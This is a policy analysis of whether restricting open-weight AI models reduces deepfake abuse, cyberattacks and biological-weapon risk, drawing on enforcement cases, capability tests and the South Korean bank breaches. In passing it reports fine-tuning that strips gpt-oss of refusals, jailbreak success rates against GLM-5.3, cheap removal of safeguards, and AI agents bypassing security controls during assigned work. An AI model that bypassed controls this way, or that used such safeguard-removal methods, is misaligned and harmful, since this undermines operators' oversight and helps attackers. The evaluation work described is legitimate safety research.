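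All the clear changes were increases. On 4chan, 86% of a sample of 1,000 opening posts asked other users to make a sexual fake, often describing the victim as a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate. The 4chan result is statistically the weakest because its section ranked first of ten, which would happen by chance one time in ten.

Users moving from MrDeepfakes probably don't explain the whole increase. That site had collected 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, while Website A alone gained 737 a week. MrDeepfakes may have been much busier towards the end, and posts on the two sites aren't equivalent, but the gap is large.

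The authors conclude that the law and the closure caused the increases, but this is less certain than their finding that activity did not fall. Posts on Website A began to diverge from the estimate in mid-March, before the House vote. A British deadline for websites to assess illegal content was also in March, and a hack took 4chan offline for much of late April.

New tools are another possible cause. A better image editor would increase deepfakes but not ordinary pornography, so the comparison sections don't correct for it. The sharpest rise in AI-generated posts on Website B came between mid-June and mid-July 2025. Black Forest Labs published the weights of a capable image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, in late June.

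The study also ended before the law took full effect in May 2026, when platforms had to start removing images on request, and it found no evidence of takedowns on the three sites. It therefore measured the effects of a closure and of a new law with little enforcement. It also counted posts rather than views. MrDeepfakes was easy to find through a search engine, so the number of people who come across this material may have fallen even as the number of posts rose.

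### Seizures, lawsuits and arrests

Enforcement increased in 2026. A year after the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law, federal prosecutors charged two men with posting thousands of sexual deepfakes of celebrities, politicians and people they knew (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*). In June the government seized the domain names of CFake and SocFake, which had published hundreds of thousands of images (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*). 4chan's requests board had closed in May, after its daily activity nearly tripled in a year. Two defendants are too few to show whether the law deters anyone, and nobody has repeated the synthetic-control study to see where the users of these sites went.

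One set of website seizures measurably reduced the number of politicians exposed in deepfake pornography. For *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched 160 websites in July 2026 for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU, and found 138 women and nine men linked to deepfake pornography. Shortly before publication, the Manhattan District Attorney's office seized eight of the sites, which ended the exposure for 19 of the 147, at least until somebody posts the images elsewhere. More than a month after another seizure, Google still returned 47 records from the seized domain.

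Shultz also found that politicians in countries with laws against deepfakes were no less exposed to them than politicians elsewhere, and attributes this to poor enforcement. The comparison is a weak test of the laws because they are hard to enforce against people abroad, such as an anonymous American who posts a fake of a Danish politician on a site in Belize. Countries with more deepfakes may also be more likely to pass laws against them, which would hide any benefit. A better test would compare private victims in countries with and without these laws, since their abusers usually live in the same country.

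In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites, which use AI to remove the clothes from people in photos. By the following June ten sites had shut down, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000 and never run such a site again, according to *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2025). By February 2026 the city had sued the operators of 22 nudifiers, according to *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026).

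Those are numbers of closed sites, and visitors could still use many others. An OECD summary, *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026), cites an estimate that YouTube and X sent over 5.7 million users to nudification apps between December 2025 and March 2026. If the two companies removed the links, casual users would find the apps less easily, and the effect would be easy to measure against that estimate.

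Closed models also generate sexualised deepfakes, and a ban on open weights would not prevent those. Shultz cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok, xAI's chatbot, generated three million sexualised deepfakes in January 2026, including 23,000 of children.

### Britain's offence of possessing an image generator

Britain has gone further than most countries by outlawing some models themselves. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a "thing" made or adapted for creating child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The term includes "a program, information in electronic form and a service", which clearly covers model weights. Unlike most other measures, the offence would apply to a private person who already has a copy of such a model.

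The offence covers only models "made or adapted" to produce abuse images, so it applies to a copy fine-tuned for that purpose but not to an ordinary image model that somebody could misuse. This means it burdens lawful users very little, but it doesn't keep the ordinary model away from someone who wants to adapt it. The police also usually have to search a suspect's devices before they can find a file. The offence will probably be most useful against people they already suspect and those who sell or share such models openly.

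A website that stores users' files commits no offence if it didn't know that a file was an illegal image generator and promptly removes it after finding out. This gives repositories such as Hugging Face a strong reason to act on reports, but little reason to search for illegal models themselves.

A separate section of the Act, *Purported intimate image generators*, covers tools for making fake intimate images of people. It applies to people who make or supply these tools, but not to people who only have one.

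It is too early to look for results from the Act. It became law on April 29, 2026, and a law firm's summary, Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), gave June 29 as the expected start date. But in late August, the government's legislation website still marked the child abuse offence as not in force, so prosecutions under it could not have caused any fall in abuse images up to then.

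The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and gets them removed, has not seen a fall in AI-generated ones. By late November 2026, IWF's *Tech companies and UK child safety agencies to test AI tools* carried a press headline saying the charity had found more of them in six months than in the whole of the previous year. These counts show a growing problem, but they depend partly on how hard the IWF looks and how many reports it receives. They would be an unreliable measure of the new offence's effect unless the charity kept its search effort constant.

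### The EU ban on nudification apps

An EU ban on nudification tools began to apply on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It prohibits selling, operating or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and any system that makes child abuse material. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). General image tools can stay on the market if they have adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

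On the first morning of the EU's ban on AI nudifiers, Mantzarlis and Shultz checked the ten most visited nudification sites and could still open nine of them in Germany and Italy (*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, 2026). The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that the site they could not open fell under Estonian law, and that the European Commission had asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of such tools.

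Mantzarlis and Shultz also uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The law protects only real people, so this doesn't prove that the sites broke it. The reporters suggest that regulators set up a legal way to test sites with photos donated by volunteers.

One day is too short a time to judge the ban, and not every government was ready to enforce it. Austria had not yet named a responsible authority, according to its Green party (Grüne, 2026). The ban may work well against companies that have European staff or need European customers, app stores and card payments. It will be harder to enforce against anonymous operators abroad, though Mantzarlis and Shultz found that the sites still relied on large companies that regulators can reach, such as Cloudflare and Google.

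Open weights make the ban easier to get round. At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family. A new site can download the weights and open the next day without asking Alibaba. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) had recommended in October that the ban also cover the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites, which put a link to a nudification app next to photos of a named woman.

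### What a good evaluation would need

Few of these cases have matching counts from before and after.

| Action | Count before | Count after | Where files or users went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's notice to GitHub, 2023 | 403 repositories | None of them on GitHub; BitTorrent downloads unknown | BitTorrent |
| Civitai's ban on models of real people, 2025 | 14.9 million downloads by December 2024 | Over 5,000 models found on Hugging Face; downloads unknown | Hugging Face, private copies |
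| Removal of Triangle104's account, 2026 | 936 repackaged language models | Not published | Copies in other accounts and services |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act and closure of MrDeepfakes, 2025 | Weekly posts on three other sites | Higher than estimated on all three | At least partly to other sites |
| Manhattan's seizure of eight sites, 2026 | 147 parliamentarians exposed | 19 fewer exposed on those sites | Unknown |
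| EU nudification ban, December 2026 | 6.3 million EU visits in October | Nine of ten sites still open on the first day | Too early to tell |

The EU ban offers the best chance of a proper evaluation because it has a recent baseline and a fixed starting date. Visits from outside the EU, about 32 million in October, could serve as a comparison group. Suppose that by March 2027 monthly visits from the EU fall by a third, from 6.3 million to 4.2 million, while visits from elsewhere fall by 10%. Without the ban, EU visits would presumably have fallen by 10% too, to about 5.7 million. The ban would then have cut visits to these sites by about 1.5 million a month, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would give 2.1 million.

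The next step is to find out where those 1.5 million visits went. If new nudification sites gained 900,000 visits from the EU because of the ban, the net reduction would be only 600,000, or about a tenth of the visits expected without it. Researchers would therefore need to update their list of sites every month. They would also have to watch for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a visitor appear to be in another country. Europeans who used them would lower the EU figure and raise the figure for everywhere else, making the ban look more effective than it was.

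A similar comparison is possible for models because Civitai still allows models of fictional characters. A researcher with its download records could compare these with the banned models of real people. The researcher could also look for copies in other repositories by searching for each file's hash, as 404 Media's reporter did through the archivists' website. This would miss altered copies, as well as private copies, which no search could find.

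These figures measure access. Finding out whether fewer people become victims requires surveys. Hawkins et al. cite one in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Asking the same question every year, in countries with and without a ban, would be cheap compared with enforcing the ban. It would also pick up images made at home with open-weight models, which do not show up in website traffic.

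## Cyberattacks with open-weight models

No government has yet restricted an open-weight model because it was good at hacking, so there are no before-and-after counts like those for deepfakes. The evidence comes from tests of the models' abilities and investigations of real attacks. In tests, the best open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best closed ones. The best-documented attacks hit South Korean banks and finance companies in the autumn of 2026. The attacker mainly used a Chinese open-weight model, probably through a reseller, but also used a closed model, so restricting the weights would probably not have stopped the attacks.

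### How far open models trail at hacking

In July 2026, AISI estimated the capability lag at 4 to 7 months, based on two kinds of test. The simpler kind has 70 tasks, each testing a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, and the hardest eight require at least ten years of experience. Each model got five attempts at each task.

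The harder test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must plan and carry out a whole attack alone. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

To measure the lag, AISI found the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

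| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Did worse than Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | More than 7 months |

The range of 4 to 7 months therefore applies only to the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2. The earlier range of 6 to 10 months covered models released between January and September 2025.

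AISI gives the range results less weight because it has only a few ranges. A model can also stall on a range either because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they are easier than a well-run company's network. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

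The open models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on narrow tasks that both always solved. AISI ran the open models through other companies, so its real costs may have differed.

Price matters most to attackers who try many targets. A thousand runs would cost $1,190 with V4-Pro and $85,000 with Opus. V4-Pro gets less far on each run, but an attacker looking for careless companies only needs to break into the easy targets. If a restriction forced this attacker to pay full price for a closed model, they could afford far fewer attempts. However, an attacker with a stolen account doesn't pay full price. DeepSeek could also keep its own service cheap without publishing any weights.

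### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Just before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, AISI tested the model jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports their findings.

One of their tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

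| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Full solves of The Last Ones | None reported | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

K3 could score 32% without a full takeover because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. Its one full solve of the range in ten attempts is more worrying. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who tried 30 equally weak networks could expect to take over three. The two institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody gives it a way in.

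They call the results preliminary, partly because K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. To measure the closed models' full ability, they switched off those models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do, but they tested K3 with its safeguards in place. A criminal with an ordinary account may therefore get less help from a more capable closed model than from K3, and the capability lag doesn't reflect this difference.

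AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would match the big jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had made in April. Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August and published the weights within about three weeks. The House committees cited an American developer's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. That developer is Anthropic, which published the comparison in Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues' *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026).

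Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. The models' safeguards differed much more. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether costs a few thousand dollars in computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

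Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, but others also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. On September 17, twelve days before Anthropic's post, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. Zhipu reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, more than double its previous model's, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Zhipu and its partners also used the model to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, so it can help defenders too.

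Two later tests support this. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result yet for an open model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, so it could also be a risk to lawful users.

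It is less clear how far GLM-5.3 trails the closed models. The House committees concluded that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month gap in cybersecurity. But *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for Epoch AI, finds that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Both could be right, because Epoch's index combines several benchmarks, while Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview at building exploits, where GLM-5.3 caught up in four to five months. A software company that has to patch its products should plan for the shorter lag.

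### The South Korean breaches

The first break-ins came to light on September 30, 2026. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) describes them as the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. By October 14, regulators had counted 16 affected companies and about 100,000 exposed records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The records included names, contact details and national identity numbers, but regulators had found no evidence that account or card numbers had leaked.

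A few companies suffered most of the damage. Yegaram Savings Bank reported about 40,000 people affected, Shinhan Bank about 25,000, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026).

The security firm CrowdStrike traced the campaign to servers the attacker controlled and published its findings in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker had left folders on these servers open to anyone. They included records of AI sessions, which is why so much is known about which models the attacker used.

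*Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) summarises the folders' contents. The attacker's main tool was ARTEX, a free Chinese program for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission. ARTEX is agentic, meaning that a language model decides what to try, the program does it, and the model uses the result to choose the next step. The attacker ran it mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, which is from the same family as the open-weight V4-Pro that AISI tested.

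The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's closed model Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can connect to other companies' models. The attacker asked Claude Code to find Telegram groups that trade in stolen Korean data. Press reports described this as help from Claude, but Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) points out that it isn't clear which model ran the remaining sessions. Anthropic's own models may or may not have taken part.

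CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers considers the attacker relatively unskilled. *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports that when a reporter asked what AI had enabled the attacker to do, he answered "All of it". The AI found flaws in websites and carried out SQL injection, an old technique that makes a website run an attacker's commands on its database. Meyers also said the attacks succeeded because security was poor. The attacker got in through supporting systems, such as a service that loan brokers use to check applications, rather than the core banking systems.

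Regulators inspected 555 financial companies and found deficiencies at 130, including missing security updates and no round-the-clock monitoring. They had repeatedly warned the industry after earlier incidents, such as a large breach at Lotte Card in 2025.

The attacker was neither clearly a casual actor nor clearly a determined one. They had little skill and, according to Bot Mutiny, no specific plan for making money. But they set up several servers, hid behind other internet addresses and kept at least three models working. An AI agent can supply the skill, so an unskilled person now needs only persistence. This weakens the usual assumption that casual actors give up early because they lack skill. Police had not established whether the attacker was one person or a group.

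The breaches also weaken an argument Nathan Lambert made on October 6, the day before CrowdStrike published its findings. Blanco reports that Lambert saw no serious attack publicly tied to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release, and thought this undermined the case for banning open models. GLM-5.3 has since been used in a serious attack, though only in a supporting role. Lambert was still right in one respect, because nothing reported about the breaches required the advanced exploit-building that had alarmed Anthropic, and a cheaper model did most of the work.

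### What the NCSC found

By November, attacks of this sort were also occurring outside Korea. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. It attributed the rise to attackers combining widely available hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). (An API lets one program use another, here an AI model.) The NCSC listed six frameworks and said ARTEX was getting the most attention. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX.

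According to the NCSC, the frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, but they exploit no new weaknesses and offer no capability that a typical attacker would not already have. This is consistent with Meyers crediting AI with everything the Korean attacker achieved, because Meyers was describing one unskilled person. Free programs that automate SQL injection have existed since the 2000s, and experienced criminals know how to use them, but a beginner might not know what to target with them or what to do with the result.

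The two accounts suggest that a restriction would affect experienced criminals and beginners differently. Without AI, experienced criminals would go back to their old tools and attack fewer targets, more slowly, while some beginners would have to stop. To have either effect, the restriction would have to remove every adequate model, since the attacks didn't need the best one.

The NCSC also said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that for now the frameworks are noisy enough for defenders to detect fairly easily.

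### Stolen and resold access to closed models

An attacker who loses access to an open model may still be able to use a closed one illegally through a reseller. The reseller opens or steals many accounts with AI companies and passes customers' requests through them, which hides the customers' identities from the AI company. If the company closes one account, the reseller can switch to another. Chinese developers allegedly used similar proxies to access American models for distillation.

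Resellers also offer open-weight models. CrowdStrike thinks the Korean attacker "likely" used DeepSeek through one, although anyone can download DeepSeek's weights for free. A reseller's customers don't have to buy or set up hardware, and the reseller may accept payment without asking who they are.

RUSI found that most documented criminal use of AI still involved closed models as of September. Besides the Cambodian scam network, it cites Anthropic's June analysis of criminals using models to write malware and steal passwords, and a May report from Google on criminals preparing a mass attack with a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google was highly confident that AI had helped develop the exploit.

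These records probably understate the role of open models, because misuse on private servers mostly goes unseen. Open models have a larger role in the Korean breaches and the NCSC's account, which both came later. However, the NCSC didn't say how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers. Without those figures, nobody can estimate how many attackers a limit on open weights would affect.

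Restricting open weights would stop more attackers if closed models were harder to get illegally. Suppose a restriction takes an open model away from 100 attackers. If 80 of them can buy resold access to an equally useful closed model, the restriction stops 20. If AI companies shut down enough resellers that only 40 can buy access, the restriction stops 60. Acting against resellers is worthwhile even without a restriction on weights, since it hinders people who already misuse closed models.

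### The Korean attacks under each kind of limit

An American release limit would not have applied to either DeepSeek or Zhipu. A Chinese limit would have, but both companies also sell access to their models. If the attacker's reseller was passing requests to DeepSeek's own service, which is possible, the attacker could have carried on as before. As the only supplier, DeepSeek would have had more control, because it could have watched for hacking and closed the reseller's accounts, but nothing suggests that it was doing so.

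Restricting only the most dangerous models might have blocked the release of GLM-5.3, but probably not that of the cheaper DeepSeek model, which the attacker used for most of the work. A three-month delay to GLM-5.3 would have lasted until after the campaign ended, but the attacker would still have had the other two models. Many companies had ignored earlier warnings, so they probably would not have used the delay to fix their systems.

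Limiting the distribution of weights would probably have made no difference. CrowdStrike's reported findings give no sign that the attacker downloaded any weights, and the companies supplying the reseller would have had their own copies. Removing ARTEX from code-sharing sites would have been more relevant, but ARTEX is ordinary software that people can copy as easily as weights, and the NCSC already lists several alternatives.

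A hosting limit had the best chance of working because someone other than the attacker was apparently running the model. That host could have noticed an account repeatedly probing Korean banks. Filters alone would have struggled, since authorised penetration testers send much the same requests. The host would also have needed to know who the customer was and whether the banks had agreed to the test. A reseller that exists to avoid such questions wouldn't ask them, so the duty would have to fall on its supplier, which would then have to cut the reseller off.

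Even then, the attacker had other models ready. If the attacker reached each of the three models by a separate route, and a hosting rule had an independent 50% chance of blocking each route, it would have had only a 12.5% chance of blocking all three. If all three models came through the same reseller, the rule would have had a 50% chance of cutting them all off. Only the route to DeepSeek has been identified, and CrowdStrike describes it only as likely. One of the three models, Grok 4.6, has closed weights, so a rule that covered only hosts of open-weight models would have left it available.

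A limit on the attacker's own computers would not have stopped the attack if the model ran in someone else's data centre. A limit on the data centre's chips could have detected the DeepSeek model, but not whether the customer had a bank's permission to attack its systems, so it would have had to block the model for everyone.

So any of these limits would most likely have delayed the attacker or led them to switch models. This conclusion depends on the attacker having used a reseller. If they had run DeepSeek on private hardware, a hosting limit would not have worked either, and only an earlier limit on the model's release could have kept it from them. The conclusion also concerns a single campaign, by an attacker who carelessly left the evidence in open folders.

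Restrictions could also have affected the defenders. South Korea's network separation rules require financial companies to keep their internal systems separate from the internet, which has made it hard for the companies to use outside AI services for security. Regulators have discussed relaxing the rules since June. An open-weight model can run inside a separated network, so it may be one of the easier ways for a Korean bank to use AI for security under the existing rules.

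### What incident data would settle the question

CrowdStrike believes the known AI hacks are a small part of the total, according to 방 (2026), in *크라우드스트라이크 "알려진 AI해킹 빙산 일각...6개 에이전트 추적"*. More reports like the current ones wouldn't help much, because they rarely identify the model and almost never describe how the attacker got it. Simple counts of AI-related security alerts would also be misleading. CrowdStrike says that over six months, AI agents that bypassed security controls while doing their assigned work triggered more alerts on its platform than people did. Those agents often belonged to CrowdStrike's own customers.

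Investigators would need to record a few more facts about each attack:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The model and version | Shows whether attackers need the most capable models or manage with older ones |
| How the attacker reached it: own hardware, a host, the developer's service or a reseller | Shows which kind of limit could have affected them |
| Whether its guardrails were working, bypassed or removed | Shows whether better guardrails would help |
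| The attacker's earlier record | Separates beginners whom AI made capable from experienced criminals it made faster |
| What the attacker did after losing access to a model | Measures substitution directly |
| The weakness that let the attacker in | Shows whether ordinary security would have prevented the attack |

A random sample of about 100 attacks would be enough to estimate the share that used open-weight models to within about ten percentage points. The sample has to be random because the attacks that make the news involve unusually large losses or unusually careless attackers. Investigators won't be able to identify the model in many cases. They should report how many, since the attackers who hide their tools best may also be the most likely to use private hardware.

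The share of AI-assisted attacks that involve open-weight models would set an upper limit on what restrictions could achieve. If it were 40%, even a perfect restriction could prevent no more than 40% of those attacks. The actual reduction would depend on how many attackers switched to substitutes, which is harder to observe. When an AI company closes a reseller's accounts, it could work with security firms to track the attackers who had relied on them. If most were attacking again within a week using another model, restricting any single model would achieve almost nothing. If many gave up or attacked far fewer targets, supporters of restriction would have their first direct evidence from real attacks.

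The rise the NCSC reported began in September, just after Zhipu published GLM-5.3, but the release may not have caused it. ARTEX was also new, and the Korean attacker relied mainly on a different model. If investigators recorded which model each attacker used, they could see whether attackers moved to GLM-5.3 after its release and whether they then succeeded more often. If attacks rose just as much among people using older models, the new frameworks would be the more likely cause, and holding back GLM-5.3 would have prevented little of the increase.

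## Biological weapons and open-weight models

Unlike hacking attacks, biological attacks are so rare that counting them reveals almost nothing about whether open-weight models make them more likely, so the evidence has to come from experiments. In trials so far, AI models helped beginners a great deal with written and computer-based biology tasks, but much less, if at all, with laboratory work. None of these trials was designed to measure what open-weight models add.

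### Few attackers and very large harm

Suppose a biological attack that causes mass deaths happens once in 50 years on average. The chance of a decade without one would be 82%. If open-weight models doubled the risk, the chance would still be 67%, so a decade without an attack would be little evidence of whether the risk had doubled. But if such an attack killed a million people on average, the doubling would cause an average of 20,000 more deaths a year. A restriction that prevented a tenth of that increase would save an average of 2,000 lives a year, but its effect would not be visible in the statistics.

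The same arithmetic can justify almost any restriction, because a large enough guess at the death toll outweighs every drawback. The argument therefore depends heavily on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of success.

Suspicious requests are more common than attacks. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its closed models for research that could have led to biological weapons (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). One user wanted help with a grant application for work on making a virus more transmissible. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) describes the blocked users as scientists. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* adds that covert accounts used American proxies to get around regional blocks.

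Such research can have a peaceful purpose, so the cases don't prove that anyone was building a weapon. If a blocked scientist switched to an open-weight model on a private server, Anthropic would have no way of knowing.

### Trials with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher, and attempted five tasks that together imitate the steps of producing a virus, using a harmless one.

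Two other studies tested beginners outside the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure involving viruses.

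| Study | Task | With AI, compared with the internet alone | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% completed them, against 6.6% | Closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
| Zhang and colleagues | Eight sets of computer-based problems | 4.16 times as accurate | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others |
| UK AI Security Institute | Writing a laboratory protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible one | Leading models |

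If 20% of people could write a feasible protocol with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would raise that to 54%, not 94%, because odds are the ratio of successes to failures. This is still a large effect. In Zhang and colleagues' study, beginners with AI beat experts without it on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison.

The trial makes a fourfold effect of AI in the laboratory unlikely, but it was too small to rule out a doubling. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without, and the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

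One explanation for the gap between written and laboratory results is that text conveys manual skill poorly. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Another is that beginners don't know what to ask. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than beginners using them. If manual skill is the main obstacle, better chatbots may not remove it, but poor questions will become less of an obstacle as people get used to AI and models need less direction.

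The laboratory trial is relevant to open-weight models even though it tested closed ones. The companies had switched off their safety classifiers for it, much as anyone can do with an open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to eight months in general capability, so they had probably caught up with the trial's models by the spring of 2026. The trial is therefore a rough guide to how much open-weight models could help a beginner at that time, but not to how much the better models available in December can help.

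In 2025, closed models could also easily substitute for open ones. Nearly 90% of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Restricting open weights would have achieved little while closed models' safeguards were so easy to bypass. Some of these safeguards have since improved. The AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to bypass the safeguards of the better protected one, though it found weaknesses in every system it tested.

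### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but not build a similar one from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. Then they trained it further on biology problems while it used a web browser.

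The altered model scored lower than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on every internal biology test except one, where it scored one point higher. OpenAI had already rated o3 below its "High" level, at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered model was generally a little better than the best open-weight models of the time, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. SecureBio, a non-profit, found in separate tests that the altered model was about equal to o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1.

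OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the model did not reach the High level even after this retraining, and that on most tests another open-weight model already scored about as well. The company was judging its own product, but the method was sound, because a test that left the guardrails on would have missed what the model could do. On one written test, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat human experts.

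Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models the way they retrained gpt-oss, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what those models could already do. The margin of safety was also small. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had decided to treat its closed ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology.

### Thinner evidence on the models of 2026

There is much less public evidence about the biological abilities of the latest Chinese models. UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3's hacking abilities, but there appears to be no similar public assessment for biology.

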